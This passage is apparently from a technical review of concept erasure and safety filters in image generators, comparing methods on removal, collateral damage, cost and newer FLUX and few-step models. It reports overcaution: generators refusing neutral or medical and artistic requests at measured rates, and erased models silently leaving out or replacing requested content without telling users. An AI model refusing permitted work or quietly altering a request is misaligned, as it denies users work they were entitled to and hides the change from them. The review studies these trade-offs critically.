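These prompts are closer to the erased concept than a green banana is, and they reveal damage that the compositional tests missed. ACE matched the base model on T2I-CompBench++ but lost 14.7% on these prompts. The version of ResAlign tuned for removal lost 41.4% on them, compared with only 5.7% on T2I-CompBench++. Some methods did better. UCE, for example, removed nudity from 93.5% of the original prompts and still drew the harmless versions almost as well as the base model.

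The base model's score is low, so the test partly measures how well Stable Diffusion 1.4 handles users' complicated prompts. Differences of two or three points between UCE, EAP and Receler mean little with 200 prompts. An average score also can't show whether a particular picture left out the man, replaced him with someone else or got the background wrong. A missing person is plausible, since nearly half of RECE's pictures for another set of nudity prompts had no recognisable person in them.

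### Why a substitution is harder to notice

When a user asks an erased model for "a man" and it returns a picture without one and without saying so, the result is equivalent to a false refusal, because the user loses as much as if they had received an error message.

A user who gets an error message at least knows that something has happened, and can rephrase the request, complain or try another service. A picture that leaves out the man the user asked for looks like a random failure, because unmodified generators also leave things out and produce a different picture each time. To tell the difference, the user would have to run the base model on the same prompt, preferably several times. A researcher with the weights can do that, but a website's customer usually can't. Someone generating hundreds of pictures for a catalogue may never look closely enough to suspect a problem.

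Complaints are also harder to make about an erased model than about a prompt filter. When a filter blocks a prompt, the operator can look it up, see which rule it triggered and reverse the decision. With an erased model, no one made a decision about the individual request, because the developer changed the weights months earlier. Restoring the missing content may require a new edit, and the operator may not know about the problem.

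Some users may prefer an imperfect picture to none. Safe Latent Diffusion's Medium setting tends to add a bikini to a nude figure, which may be fine for someone who wanted a beach scene. The harm is greater when the user asked for the picture because of the part that was left out, as with a figure study for an anatomy class.

Commercial systems now also deliberately replace unsafe requests with safe ones. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), the company trained the generator's thinking mode, which reasons before it draws, to do this with adversarial requests. On prompts designed to break the rules, 6.7% of the images from this mode violated policy before the final filters, compared with 22.0% from the standard mode. OpenAI does not say in the card whether the user learns that the request has changed.

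OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reports that, for the release's main model, 77.0% of prompts designed to produce violating images led to a safe picture, the filters blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% led to an unsafe picture that the user would have seen. The filters blocked 89.1% of sexual prompts, while 87.7% of hateful prompts led to a safe picture. Some of the safe pictures may be toned-down versions of the request, and others may come from prompts that failed to elicit anything bad. The card has no matching breakdown for harmless prompts, which would show how often the model tones down requests that needed no change.

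### Art, medicine and breastfeeding

Defences against nudity are most likely to make mistakes on nudity that most people accept, in paintings, medical illustrations, breastfeeding guides and historical photographs. Imagen 3 refused 68.0% of the requests in OVERT's sexual-content category and FLUX1.1 Pro refused 62.0%, but the category does not cover this kind of nudity. Its published examples include a school nurse handing out leaflets on safe sex and a teenager in a library researching the influence of adult films, which mention sex without calling for a nude figure.

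In OpenAI's 2025 tests on erotic content, the complete system refused 11.6% of the allowed requests from human testers and 14.1% of the automatically generated ones. OpenAI doesn't report separate rates for art or medicine.

*CuRe* (2025), which tests how well generators handle cultural subjects, found that DALL-E 3 returned a picture for 78.5% of art requests, 33.5% of requests about people, and at least 94% of those about architecture, celebrations, fashion and food. Stable Diffusion 1.5 returned pictures for at least 95% of requests in every category. *CuRe* attributes the missing pictures to built-in safety filters, but the results don't show how many of the art requests involved nudity.

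There is even less evidence about suppressed models. Koma and colleagues removed the nudity from their prompts before testing, so their scores don't show how the models handle a request for a classical nude. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues test nine erasure and guidance methods on risky prompts and measure the side effects with FID and CLIPScore. Neither study tests requests for a mastectomy diagram or a picture of a mother feeding her baby. EraseBench comes closest by listing the Venus de Milo among the things that should survive the erasure of nudity, but one statue can't represent all these uses.

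### Whose pictures the filters block

The original Stable Diffusion safety checker blocks few pictures overall. *Evaluating a Synthetic Image Dataset Generated with Stable Diffusion* (2022) found that it blacked out 4,620 images, or 1.76% of a large set generated from dictionary terms. One false alarm was for the term "System Clock". In *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023), the checker flagged 36 of 4,614 pictures made from ordinary web captions.

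Those blocks may affect some groups more than others. Gender, and especially "woman", contributed strongly to the flags in the second study. The study could not determine whether Stable Diffusion drew more sexual pictures from captions about women or the checker flagged pictures of women more readily, and 36 pictures are too few to separate the two explanations. Only the second would be a fault in the filter.

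*Stereotypes and Smut* (2023) tested prompts about gender identity. Of the identities tested, "transgender" most often led to a blacked-out picture from Stable Diffusion. DALL-E 2 refused some prompts for a portrait of a smiling cisgender, trans or transgender person stroking a dog on a couch. These are clear false refusals, and the identity term seems to have caused them.

*Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models* (2023) found an 11.5% gap between feminine-presenting and masculine-presenting people in the effect of a filter for sexually explicit content. It recommends that developers tune a filter to block explicit images while keeping the difference between groups small.

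All four studies concern external filters. The comparable question for an erased model is whether it fails more often on harmless requests for images of women than of men, or of one ethnic group than another. *EMMA* instead measured who appears when the prompt doesn't specify. Bui and colleagues found that erasing nudity harmed "women", "men" and "person" more than most other words, so a difference between groups is worth looking for. An easy first test would be to score the prompts about men and women separately in Koma and colleagues' 200 harmless rewrites, but the published table gives only the overall average.

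### Generators from 2026

The systems tested in OVERT date from 2023 and 2024, and developers have changed their policies since. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, OpenAI's head of model behaviour described the 2025 launch of image generation in GPT-4o as a move from blanket refusals in sensitive areas to a more precise approach. OVERT's figures for DALL-E 3 may therefore not apply to its successors.

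*IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of stereotypes, tested four image generators with 1,831 neutral prompts, such as "A person sprinting on a track field". Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of requests, compared with 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT Image 2. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and Qwen-Image, an open model from Alibaba, returned an image every time.

A missing picture could be the result of a technical fault rather than a refusal. Most of Nano Banana 2's missing pictures were for prompts drawn from stereotypes about race, religion and profession. That would fit a safety filter, but those three subjects also supply about two thirds of the benchmark. If a filter did block these prompts, it was probably reacting to the scene, because the prompts leave out the stereotyped attribute. Since all of the scenes come from recorded stereotypes, 21.2% would be far too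 high an estimate for everyday requests.

*FVH-Bench* (2026) asks for pictures that look unremarkable but would help someone do harm. Nano Banana 2 refused 2.99% of these requests and GPT Image 2 refused 5.38%, the highest rate of the eleven generators tested. Nano Banana 2 also draws nothing for a fifth of neutral scenes. Those scenes come from a different benchmark, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but the generator seems to be judging requests by how they sound.

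Other reports are anecdotal, so they show which requests fail but not how often. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which tests AI tools for designing interactive stories, records that GPT Image 2 refused to draw a map for a game about escaping from a mental hospital. In the thread *Nano Banana Pro* on Google's developer forum, people working in fashion complain that the generator of that name blocks swimwear and lingerie advertising, and one says it also blocked an image of a fully clothed couple on a motorcycle.

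Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), which cover Nano Banana Pro and Nano Banana 2, give no false-refusal rate. OpenAI's cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 don't give one either, although the company had published such rates for GPT-4o's image generator a year earlier.

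## FLUX and few-step models: do the findings carry over?

Open generators have changed since Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 in ways that affect erasure. The denoiser is now usually a transformer that processes text and image together and predicts a velocity instead of noise. The text encoder is much larger, and many models generate an image in one to four steps. Most of the newer tests use Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1 dev, a 12-billion-parameter model from Black Forest Labs. Both date from 2024, so they are closer to current generators than Stable Diffusion 1.4 but no longer new.

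### What the new designs break

UCE edits cross-attention matrices, but FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 have no cross-attention layers. These models join words and image patches into one sequence in which every element attends to every other, so after the first block the word vectors depend on the unfinished image.

Grebe, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *GEM*, could apply UCE only to the two layers of FLUX.1 dev that first take in the text. They could not adapt it to Stable Diffusion 3.5 because that model combines the outputs of its text encoders before its text-input layers. Ziv and Sharif (2026), in *Haste Makes Waste?*, edited these layers in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, but the share of pictures containing nudity fell only from 24.3% to 18.5%.

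ESD adapts more easily because it needs only the model's predictions. A flow-matching model learns from a straight-line mixture of a clean image x₀ and noise x₁:

z = (1 − σ)x₀ + σx₁

FLUX predicts a velocity, x₁ − x₀, the noise minus the image. If a number is 0.2 in the image and 1.0 in the noise, the velocity is 0.8. ESD's formula works with velocities in place of noise predictions, but its results depend heavily on the settings. In Grebe and colleagues' tests on FLUX.1 dev, ESD reduced nudity on I2P prompts only from 20.2% to 17.6%. When Ziv and Sharif searched for the best settings for each model and used more explicit prompts, nudity fell from 25.6% to 5.7%.

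The larger text encoder, T5, causes trouble for methods that compare word vectors. In *EraseAnything++*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched T5's vocabulary for the words closest to "nude" and got "lean", "deer" and "girl". EAP looks for concepts that erasure might damage among the target's nearest words, so a list like that would mislead it. T5's output for a prompt is also about 18 times larger than CLIP's, which makes such a search much slower. Fan and colleagues ask a language model for suitable words instead.

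### Guidance without a separate prediction

Safe Latent Diffusion corrects the difference between the model's predictions with and without the prompt. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large still makes both predictions. FLUX.1 dev takes the guidance scale as an input and returns an already guided prediction in one pass, so there is no difference to correct.

An operator could run FLUX.1 dev two extra times at each step, once with an empty prompt and once with a description of the unwanted content. That would triple the number of denoiser runs, a much larger increase than on a model with ordinary guidance. The extra predictions would also differ from the unguided ones that safety guidance was designed for.

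The timing also fails in a four-step model. Every setting except Max has a warm-up of at least seven steps, so the model would finish the image before any correction began. Only Max, which weakens the prompt the most, would have any effect.

*Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) describes a further weakness of negative prompts. If a short prompt names the unwanted concept, the predictions for the prompt and the negative prompt are nearly the same, so guidance amplifies a difference close to zero and the concept survives. The paper's method instead removes the part of the velocity that points towards the concept, and it requires no training.

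### EraseAnything++ on FLUX.1 dev

EraseAnything++ fine-tunes a small adapter with a version of the ESD loss, a penalty on attention to the erased word, and two terms that protect other concepts. Its main addition is a rule for when erasure and preservation conflict. Write g_e for the gradient of the erasure loss and g_p for the gradient of the preservation loss. If they conflict by more than a tolerance ε, the training step follows

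d = g_e + λg_p, with λ = (−g_p·g_e − ε) / ‖g_p‖²

If g_e = (1, 0), g_p = (−0.6, 0.8) and ε = 0.1, then λ is 0.5 and d is (0.7, 0.4). The step keeps 70% of its movement along the erasure gradient but raises the preservation loss by only 0.1 per unit of step size instead of 0.6. Calculating both gradients would double the computation needed for training, so in practice the method adjusts λ according to the latest change in the preservation loss.

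The table gives some of Fan and colleagues' results. The first three columns of figures are for models with nudity erased. The last two are for models with 100 artists' styles erased, and give the CLIPScore for those styles and for 100 others that should have remained.

| Method | Body parts detected | FID | CLIPScore | Erased styles | Other styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 605 | 21.32 | 30.87 | – | – |
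| EraseAnything++ | 182 | 21.67 | 30.35 | 20.71 | 27.32 |
| UCE | 173 | 30.71 | 24.56 | 21.31 | 25.70 |
| MACE | 256 | 24.15 | 29.52 | 22.59 | 28.58 |
| ESD-u | 312 | 22.48 | 28.07 | 19.66 | 19.55 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 356 | 24.26 | 27.43 | 29.63 | 28.90 |

EraseAnything++ removed about as much nudity as UCE and changed FID and CLIPScore far less. UCE removed slightly more only because the detector also counts armpits, bellies and feet. Without those, each method left 58 detections, compared with 228 for the base model.

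The style results don't include a score for the base model, so the loss can only be estimated. Forget-Me-Not barely erased anything, which suggests that an unchanged model would score around 29. On that assumption, EraseAnything++ lost one to two points on styles it should have preserved. MACE preserved those styles better but removed the targeted ones less thoroughly. ESD-u reduced both groups to the same level, so it removed the other artists' styles along with the targeted ones.

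### The GEM protocol

Average scores can hide the loss of a particular neighbouring concept, so Grebe and colleagues check specific ones. They erase Albert Einstein, Angela Merkel and the cartoon characters Stitch and Son Goku from FLUX.1 dev, one at a time. After erasing a real person, they check whether the model can still generate Hillary Clinton, Nelson Mandela and Barack Obama, and after erasing a character, they check Pikachu, Naruto and Snoopy.

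For each name, the team generates 100 pictures, ten from each of ten templates such as "a photo of [name]". Gemini 2.5 Flash then answers whether each picture shows that person or character, with instructions to answer no if unsure.

To measure general quality, the team generates pictures for 10,000 COCO prompts with both the original and the erased model and calculates the FID between the two sets. In separate tests for nudity and gore, the team counts unsafe pictures with automatic detectors.

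The method that Grebe and colleagues propose, also called GEM, trains the model's velocity for the unwanted prompt towards the velocity for a replacement such as "a person", and away from its original value. The loss is

max(0, d₊ − η × d₋)

where d₊ is the distance to the replacement's velocity and d₋ the distance to the original one. It reaches zero once the first distance is no more than η times the second. The table shows how often the three neighbours remained recognisable.

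| Method | Einstein erased | Merkel erased | Stitch erased | Son Goku erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 54.7% | 68.3% | 91.7% | 70.7% |
| UCE | 77.3% | 73.0% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| EraseFlow | 58.0% | 16.7% | 86.0% | 67.7% |
| GEM | 83.0% | 74.7% | 93.0% | 77.0% |

The base model scored 100% in every column, and every method left the target in at most 8% of pictures. GEM did best on real people and UCE on characters. A single neighbouring concept can lose much more than the averages suggest. After GEM erased Son Goku, Naruto appeared in only 34% of the pictures meant to show him.

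UCE appears to do almost no harm to image quality in Grebe and colleagues' test. With nudity erased, its FID against the original model's images was 2.47, the lowest of any method, and its CLIPScore did not fall. In Fan and colleagues' test, UCE had the worst FID and CLIPScore of all the methods. The two tests measured FID against different references, but that can't explain the disagreement over CLIPScore. More likely the teams tested different edits, since UCE barely reduced nudity in Grebe and colleagues' test (from 20.2% to 18.7% on I2P) but removed most of it in Fan and colleagues' test.

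### BEM and the loss of Nelson Mandela

*BEM* (Leghettas and Püschel, 2026) keeps GEM's training procedure but replaces its loss. An ordinary squared-error loss weights errors equally in every direction, whereas BEM learns a loss that can weight errors along the direction separating the concept from its replacement differently from other errors. A second training loop adjusts that loss based on how well the resulting model erases the concept and how little its response to the replacement prompt changes. This raises the time to erase one person or character from under two minutes to about 77 minutes.

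After BEM erased Einstein, the three neighbours, Clinton, Obama and Mandela, were recognisable in 72.7% of pictures, against 93.3% after GEM. Clinton and Obama were recognisable in 97% and 100% of their pictures after BEM, but Mandela was recognisable in 21%, compared with 81% after GEM. With 100 pictures of each person, the gap for Mandela is too large to be due to chance.

Leghettas and Püschel attribute the loss to more complete erasure. Einstein was not recognisable in any of BEM's pictures, but he was in one in ten of GEM's, often with his hair and moustache. They suggest that BEM also removed facial features Einstein shares with Mandela. That is plausible for this pair, but BEM also removed Stitch completely, and the neighbouring characters survived in 96.7% of pictures. A likelier explanation is that BEM checks for collateral damage only on the replacement prompt, so its training includes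 no check on prompts that name Mandela.

For the other three erasures on FLUX.1 dev, the differences in retention between BEM and GEM were too small to distinguish from noise. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, BEM removed more of Stitch than GEM did, but it preserved neighbouring concepts in 92.0% of pictures, compared with 97.0% for GEM.

These percentages are not comparable with those in the previous table. Gemini 2.5 Flash was no longer available to new users, so Leghettas and Püschel used Qwen2.5-VL as the judge instead. GEM's score for Einstein's neighbours was 93.3% in their run and 83.0% in the original paper.

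BEM also reduced gore much more than GEM, from 53.9% of pictures to 14.4%, with a slightly better FID. But in two of the six pictures in one published example, it turned a pig into a clothed figure without warning the user.

### Models that draw in four steps

Few-step models are trained to imitate a slower model, often called the teacher, but generate images in only one to four large steps. Ziv and Sharif found that ESD usually worked less well on few-step models. The HPSv2 scores in the table rate pictures from harmless prompts, using a model trained on human preferences.

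| Model | Steps | Nudity before | Nudity after ESD | HPSv2 before | HPSv2 after ESD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 28 | 24.3% | 8.2% | 0.2905 | 0.2877 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo | 4 | 32.3% | 15.0% | 0.2874 | 0.2845 |
| FLUX.1 dev | 50 | 25.6% | 5.7% | 0.2938 | 0.2947 |
| FLUX.1 schnell | 4 | 23.5% | 17.9% | 0.2909 | 0.2796 |

Turbo lost about as much quality as Large but kept nearly twice as much nudity. FLUX.1 schnell did worst. ESD removed less than a quarter of its nudity and lowered its HPSv2 score by 0.011, almost four times the difference between the unedited schnell and dev models.

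Strongly distilled models are more sensitive to edits. The same relative change to the weights altered schnell's predictions about four times as much as dev's, and Turbo's about twice as much as Large's.

The other reason is that Turbo and schnell were trained to produce guided predictions in a single pass. Suppose the teacher predicts 0.20 without a prompt and 0.30 with "nudity", and the student was trained to reproduce the teacher's predictions at a guidance scale of 3.5. The student then predicts 0.20 + 3.5 × 0.10 = 0.55 for "nudity", and the difference ESD uses grows from 0.10 to 0.35.

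A larger difference does not necessarily matter by itself. At η = 1, ESD's target for the student would be 0.20 − 0.35 = −0.15. The edited teacher would reach the same value after guidance, since 0.20 + 3.5 × (0.10 − 0.20) = −0.15. However, the student's prediction without a prompt does not stay at 0.20. Distillation often never trains this prediction directly, but it changes the weights that this prediction shares with the one it does train.

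As a result, the direction that ESD treats as "nudity" differs between fast and slow models. On a scale where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated, Ziv and Sharif measured a similarity of 0.30 between Turbo and Large and only 0.07 between schnell and dev, although dev may not be schnell's actual teacher. They name absorbed guidance as a main cause. But when they trained the original EraseAnything with guidance switched off, on two models that allow this, it removed less nudity and preserved quality no better. This fits the calculation above, in which the change of direction causes the harm.

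### Erasure designed for few-step models

Ziv and Sharif's own method, DICE, keeps the ESD loss but changes the training pictures. ESD normally trains on half-finished pictures from the model's steps. In a few-step model these are mostly noise, and the distortion is worst on such noisy pictures. DICE instead mixes finished pictures with a random amount of noise. Another loss term keeps the edited model close to the unedited few-step model.

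DICE cut nudity to 3.2% on Turbo and 4.6% on schnell, while HPSv2 fell by 0.0044 and 0.0022 respectively. On schnell, DICE removed far more nudity than ESD and reduced image quality less. But a second detector, the Stable Diffusion safety checker, still flagged 43.1% of Turbo's images, so the low nudity figures depend partly on the choice of detector. When Turbo generated images in a single step, HPSv2 fell further, by 0.0126.

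Patel, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, adapt another family of methods, which train a model to prefer a safe picture over an unsafe one for the same prompt. These methods usually compare errors in the predicted noise. In an ordinary diffusion model, that error is proportional to the error in the predicted finished picture:

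‖x₀ − f(x_t)‖² = ((1 − α) / α) × ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t)‖²

Here x₀ is the clean picture, f(x_t) is the model's prediction of it from the noisy version x_t, ε is the true noise, ε_θ is the predicted noise, and α is the share of the original picture's signal that remains. Some few-step models compute the finished picture with a different formula, which mixes in part of the noisy input. The error in the predicted picture is then no longer proportional to the error in the predicted noise, and training on the noise error removes the concept less well.

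Patel and colleagues' method, CePU, predicts the finished picture from each of two neighbouring noise levels and measures the gap between the predictions. Training shrinks this gap for the safe picture and widens it for the unsafe one. To keep training simple, CePU leaves out the interactions between distant steps that appear in the full derivation. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that this omission makes their objective a heuristic.

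An alternative is to erase the concept from the slow model and distil that model again. Patel and colleagues cite 32 GPU-hours for one published distillation and 36 hours on 72 GPUs for another. CePU takes about 15 minutes on one GPU, and they report that it performs comparably to erasing first and then distilling.

Patel and colleagues also plot removal against how well the model keeps its other abilities, for several methods and model families. They report strong retention for CePU. Curves like these are more useful than single results because readers can compare methods at equal levels of removal.

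### Smaller damage or fewer tests?

General quality scores suggest that erasure does little harm to FLUX.1 dev. HPSv2 was practically unchanged after ESD, and EraseAnything++ raised FID by only 0.35. But on Stable Diffusion 1.4, FID didn't reflect most of AdvUnlearn's damage to composition. Fan and colleagues found that AdvUnlearn raised FID by about one point on FLUX.1 dev, which doesn't show whether the method also makes FLUX mix up colours and drop objects.

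Erasing a concept still appears to damage neighbouring concepts on FLUX. When ESD erased a celebrity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, recognition of similar celebrities fell by 13 points in *EMMA*. On FLUX.1 dev, the neighbours' scores fell by 45 points when ESD erased Einstein and by 32 when it erased Merkel. The tests differ in their prompts and judges, and three famous neighbours are a very small sample, so this doesn't establish that FLUX is more fragile. *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues, 2026) also applies its method to FLUX, but its conclusion that preserving close neighbours, such as Will Smith when erasing Barack Obama, "remains unsolved" is based on tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

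Few-step models seem to fare worse, at least with older methods, which removed much less of the target concept from schnell than from dev and reduced image quality more. DICE shows that much of this is avoidable.

The largest gap in these studies is in measuring composition. The GEM protocol, which BEM also follows, does not include GenEval, T2I-CompBench++ or TIFA. Fan and colleagues rely mainly on FID and CLIPScore, and Ziv and Sharif on HPSv2. Fan and colleagues also asked 20 people to rate pictures on how well they followed the prompt and on other qualities. EraseAnything++ did best overall, but these ratings don't show whether an erased model has trouble with counting, colours or layout. Newer generators follow complex prompts better than Stable Diffusion 1.4, so a loss would be easier to detect with a compositional test.

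Grebe and colleagues ask for harder tests, using prompts close to the erased concept. For example, a model with nudity erased should still generate a surfer at the beach in ordinary beach clothes.

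## Adding suppression to a generator already in use

Suppose a company runs an openly released image generator for paying customers and decides that the generator must stop drawing certain things. The company uses the list that Moon and colleagues used to test erasure methods: ten celebrities, ten artists' styles, ten characters, and three kinds of unsafe content (nudity, violence and disturbing scenes). Retraining on filtered images is impractical. *MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that retraining Stable Diffusion would take a single A100, a data-centre GPU, more than 150,000 hours, or about 17 years. The company can instead change the existing weights, steer each image as it is generated, or put filters around the model.

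### Computing time and storage

Moon and colleagues timed each method on one A6000 workstation GPU with Stable Diffusion 1.5. They made a separate edited model for each of the 30 named concepts and one model for all the unsafe content, so the company's list takes 31 edits. The table shows the total times.

| Method | One named concept | All 31 edits | GPU memory | Storage per edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
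| UCE | 6 seconds | 3 minutes | 7 GB | 3.28 GB |
| Ablating Concepts | 15 to 60 minutes | 16 hours | 12 GB | 0.12 GB |
| Receler | 100 minutes | 52 hours | 18 GB | 0.01 GB |
| ESD | 106 minutes | 55 hours | 19 GB | 3.28 GB |
| MACE | 137 minutes | 71 hours | 12 GB | 4.07 GB |
| Selective Amnesia | 476 hours | 619 days | 43 GB | 6.15 GB |

Selective Amnesia is the only impractical method, because it estimates how much each weight matters to what the model already knows and then trains for 200 passes over its data. The others would finish within three days on one GPU. Storage is not an obstacle, since 31 full model copies from ESD would take up about 102 GB. Receler needs little storage because it saves only the small layers it adds.

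Adding suppression to newer models doesn't necessarily take longer. On FLUX.1 dev, Leghettas and Püschel needed about four minutes to remove nudity with GEM and eight to remove gore. Their own method, BEM, took three and a half hours for nudity and nearly two for gore. Both methods train an adapter with 7.5 million weights, while the model has 12 billion. At two bytes per weight, the adapter takes up 15 MB and the model 24 GB.

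Training only the text encoder is probably quicker than ESD, because the denoiser doesn't have to run. For SAGE, Yousaf and colleagues don't give a training time, but they went through 6,911 pairs of unsafe and safe prompts twice in batches of 128, which comes to 108 steps, compared with ESD's 1,000. The pairs came from an existing collection of unsafe prompts, and the published tests cover only unsafe content. To remove Pikachu this way, the company would have to write its own pairs and test whether the method works for characters.

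### Different methods for different concepts

Moon and colleagues ranked seven methods on nine measures. UCE had the best average rank, 2.8, and is the fastest of the six that change the model's weights. That rank alone is a poor basis for a company's choice, though, because UCE left nudity in 51.4% of the pictures meant to show it, compared with 51.5% for the unedited model. Other teams removed far more nudity with UCE, so the result may depend on the words Moon and colleagues gave it.

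The next table shows results by kind of concept. Each cell gives the percentage of pictures that still showed the target, then the percentage of related words that the model drew correctly.

| Kind of concept | Base model | UCE | ESD | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 63 / 48 | 0 / 37 | 9 / 20 | 1 / 23 |
| Characters | 68 / 58 | 3 / 50 | 5 / 33 | 3 / 37 |
| Artists' styles | 64 / 70 | 36 / 70 | 10 / 38 | 4 / 34 |
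| Unsafe content | 65 / 61 | 60 / 57 | 34 / 12 | 27 / 33 |

UCE is the obvious choice for the celebrities and characters. It removed them about as well as Receler and did less damage to related concepts, and removing all 20 would take two minutes. For styles, the company has to choose between leaving a third of the target pictures unchanged and losing half of the related words. None of the three methods handled unsafe content well. Combining methods might therefore be sensible, but Moon and colleagues tested each one alone, so the company would have to test the combination itself.

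### Thirty erasures in one model

The company needs one model that lacks every concept on its list. Making 31 separate edits gives it 31 models, each lacking one concept. To use them, it would have to detect which listed concept a prompt asks for and send the prompt to the matching model. A system that can do this reliably could decline the request instead.

A developer who wants to erase many concepts could fine-tune the same model on one concept after another or on all of them together. Lu and colleagues report that earlier fine-tuning methods perform noticeably worse with about 100 concepts either way, because training on later concepts weakens the erasure of earlier ones, and concepts trained together interfere with one another.

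MACE, their own method, works in three stages:

1. A formula like UCE's edits the cross-attention matrices so that other words in the prompt stop hinting at the target. In "an airplane over a city", the vector for "city" absorbs something of the airplane, because the text encoder lets each word's vector reflect the words before it. The edit gives "city" the keys and values that it would have if the prompt said "sky" instead of "airplane".
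2. For each concept, MACE generates eight pictures, marks where the concept appears, and trains a small adapter to reduce the attention that those areas pay to the concept's name.
3. Another formula merges the adapters into one set of weights.

The usual way to merge adapters is a weighted average whose weights add up to one. With 30 adapters of equal weight, each would act at a thirtieth of its strength. MACE instead looks for the matrix W that minimises

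Σᵢ Σⱼ ‖W eⱼ − (W′ + ΔWᵢ) eⱼ‖² + λ Σₚ ‖W eₚ − W_old eₚ‖²

W′ is the matrix after the first stage, ΔWᵢ is the adapter for concept i, and eⱼ is a word vector from a prompt that names the concept. Minimizing the first sum pushes the merged matrix to act like the right adapter for each erased concept, and minimizing the second limits changes to its output for other words. This is the same kind of least-squares problem that UCE solves, so here too the result is a compromise where word vectors overlap.

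Erasing one person can also damage images of others who share part of that person's name. Lu and colleagues give the example of the actors Paul Walker and Paul Wesley. The first denoising steps produce a vague face that could become either actor, and the identity appears later. MACE therefore trains mostly on later steps, so that removing one Paul does less harm to the others. Lu and colleagues add that the gain is small for short lists and for names with nothing in common.

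The damage generally grows as more concepts are erased. UCE's general scores held up with 100 artists erased but collapsed at 500. Widening the target can also cause damage, as it did when Chen and colleagues gave MACE 14 keywords instead of nudity alone. Yousaf and colleagues extended SAGE to violence and illegal activity with 8,931 more prompt pairs. The extended version's CLIPScore was 24.9, compared with 26.4 for the version that targets only nudity and 26.5 for the base model.

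*HOSE* (2026) presents an erasure method that projects unwanted directions out of the word vectors, and explains why the make-up of a list matters as well as its length. Unrelated concepts should overlap little, so their edits can be nearly independent, but related concepts may share directions and interact. The company's list has both kinds. Mario and Elon Musk have little in common, but Monet, Manet, Renoir and Cézanne are closely related. The paper tests the method mainly on single concepts.

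*Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (2026) makes use of overlap by grouping related targets under a broader category and erasing each group together. This shrank the adapters from 28.5 MB to 7.11 MB and barely changed the results. Freezing half of each adapter and keeping the ordinary training loss during erasure did more to protect related concepts than grouping did. With all three techniques, accuracy on other concepts from the same domain was 72.94%, compared with 60.50% without them, while recognition of the erased concepts rose only from 4.36% to 5.83%. FID on COCO differed by about one point, so it again reflected little of the 12-point difference in accuracy on neighbouring concepts. According to the paper, the method may remove less when the targets have no category in common.

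### Adding a name later

The list of concepts to suppress will also change, for example when another rights holder complains. Sun, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *ActErase*, point out that adding a target to a fine-tuned model often means retraining it completely. Their method works during generation and needs no training. It first runs Stable Diffusion 1.5 on a prompt with the unwanted concept and on an unrelated prompt, then compares the activations (the numbers passing through the network) in the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. A mask marks the activations that stand out for the unwanted concept. When the model generates a picture, the method replaces the marked activations with averages recorded from the unrelated prompt.

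For several concepts, the program marks every activation that appears in at least one mask and averages the replacements where masks overlap. Adding a concept therefore requires only one new mask, but the marked region can only grow as masks are added. If each mask covered 1% of the activations and none overlapped, 31 masks would replace 31% of the original activations.

After suppressing only nudity, Sun and colleagues counted 6 exposed body parts in pictures from the I2P prompts, down from 665. FID improved from 17.00 to 16.65, while CLIPScore fell from 31.38 to 30.42. They ran no compositional test on these pictures, so the method may have side effects that neither score detects.

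### Testing the edited model

Testing a generator after adding suppression can take longer than adding it. For each of 33 concepts, the benchmark by Moon and colleagues has 10,000 English prompts, 5,000 translated prompts and 1,000 prompts designed to bring the concept back. With one picture per prompt, that is 528,000 pictures, which would take one GPU more than 24 days at four seconds each.

A smaller check could focus on harmless requests. Ten pictures for each of the 100 words closest to each target would make 31,000 pictures, counting the unsafe content as one target. TIFA would add 4,081 and GenEval 2,212. At four seconds each, generating them all would take about 41 hours, compared with three minutes for the UCE edits. The company would also have to run the same prompts through the original model once to tell which failures the edits caused.

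A company with customers abroad also needs some of the translated prompts. When Moon and colleagues erased celebrities with Ablating Concepts, the celebrities still appeared in 2.2% of pictures from English prompts and 12.8% from prompts in five other languages. With UCE, both figures were 0.1%.

Small samples can exaggerate or hide differences between methods. Leghettas and Püschel made 100 pictures per concept and tested whether the differences could be chance. Angela Merkel remained recognisable in 6% of pictures after one method and 1% after the other, and they treat this gap as noise. The scores also depend on the automatic judge, and they changed when the researchers had to replace the one from earlier work. A company that plans to repeat its tests for years should choose a judge it can run itself.

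### Each new model version

An edit applies to only one set of weights, so when the company moves to a new generator, it has to repeat both the edit and the tests. Results from the old generator are a poor guide to how the edit will affect the new one. *AlignGuard* (2024) applied the same defence to three versions of Stable Diffusion and measured the unwanted share, which is the proportion of I2P pictures that its detectors flagged.

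| Model | Unwanted share | FID | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 36% → 11% | 69.77 → 70.96 | 33.52 → 32.32 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 35% → 12% | 70.45 → 71.99 | 34.99 → 34.13 |
| SDXL | 31% → 8% | 68.90 → 75.20 | 35.60 → 34.67 |

The defence removed about the same amount each time. FID rose by 1.2 points on the first model and 6.3 on the third, which suggests that the side effects grew. But CLIPScore fell most on the first model, so which model the defence harmed most depends on the measure.

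SAGE also cost more on Stable Diffusion 2.1 than on 1.4. Settings don't always carry over between models. Leghettas and Püschel had to change the learning rate, the number of steps and the strength of the edit when they moved BEM from FLUX.1 dev to Stable Diffusion 3.5. With the new settings, removing one character took more than seven hours, up from about 77 minutes.

### What customers add

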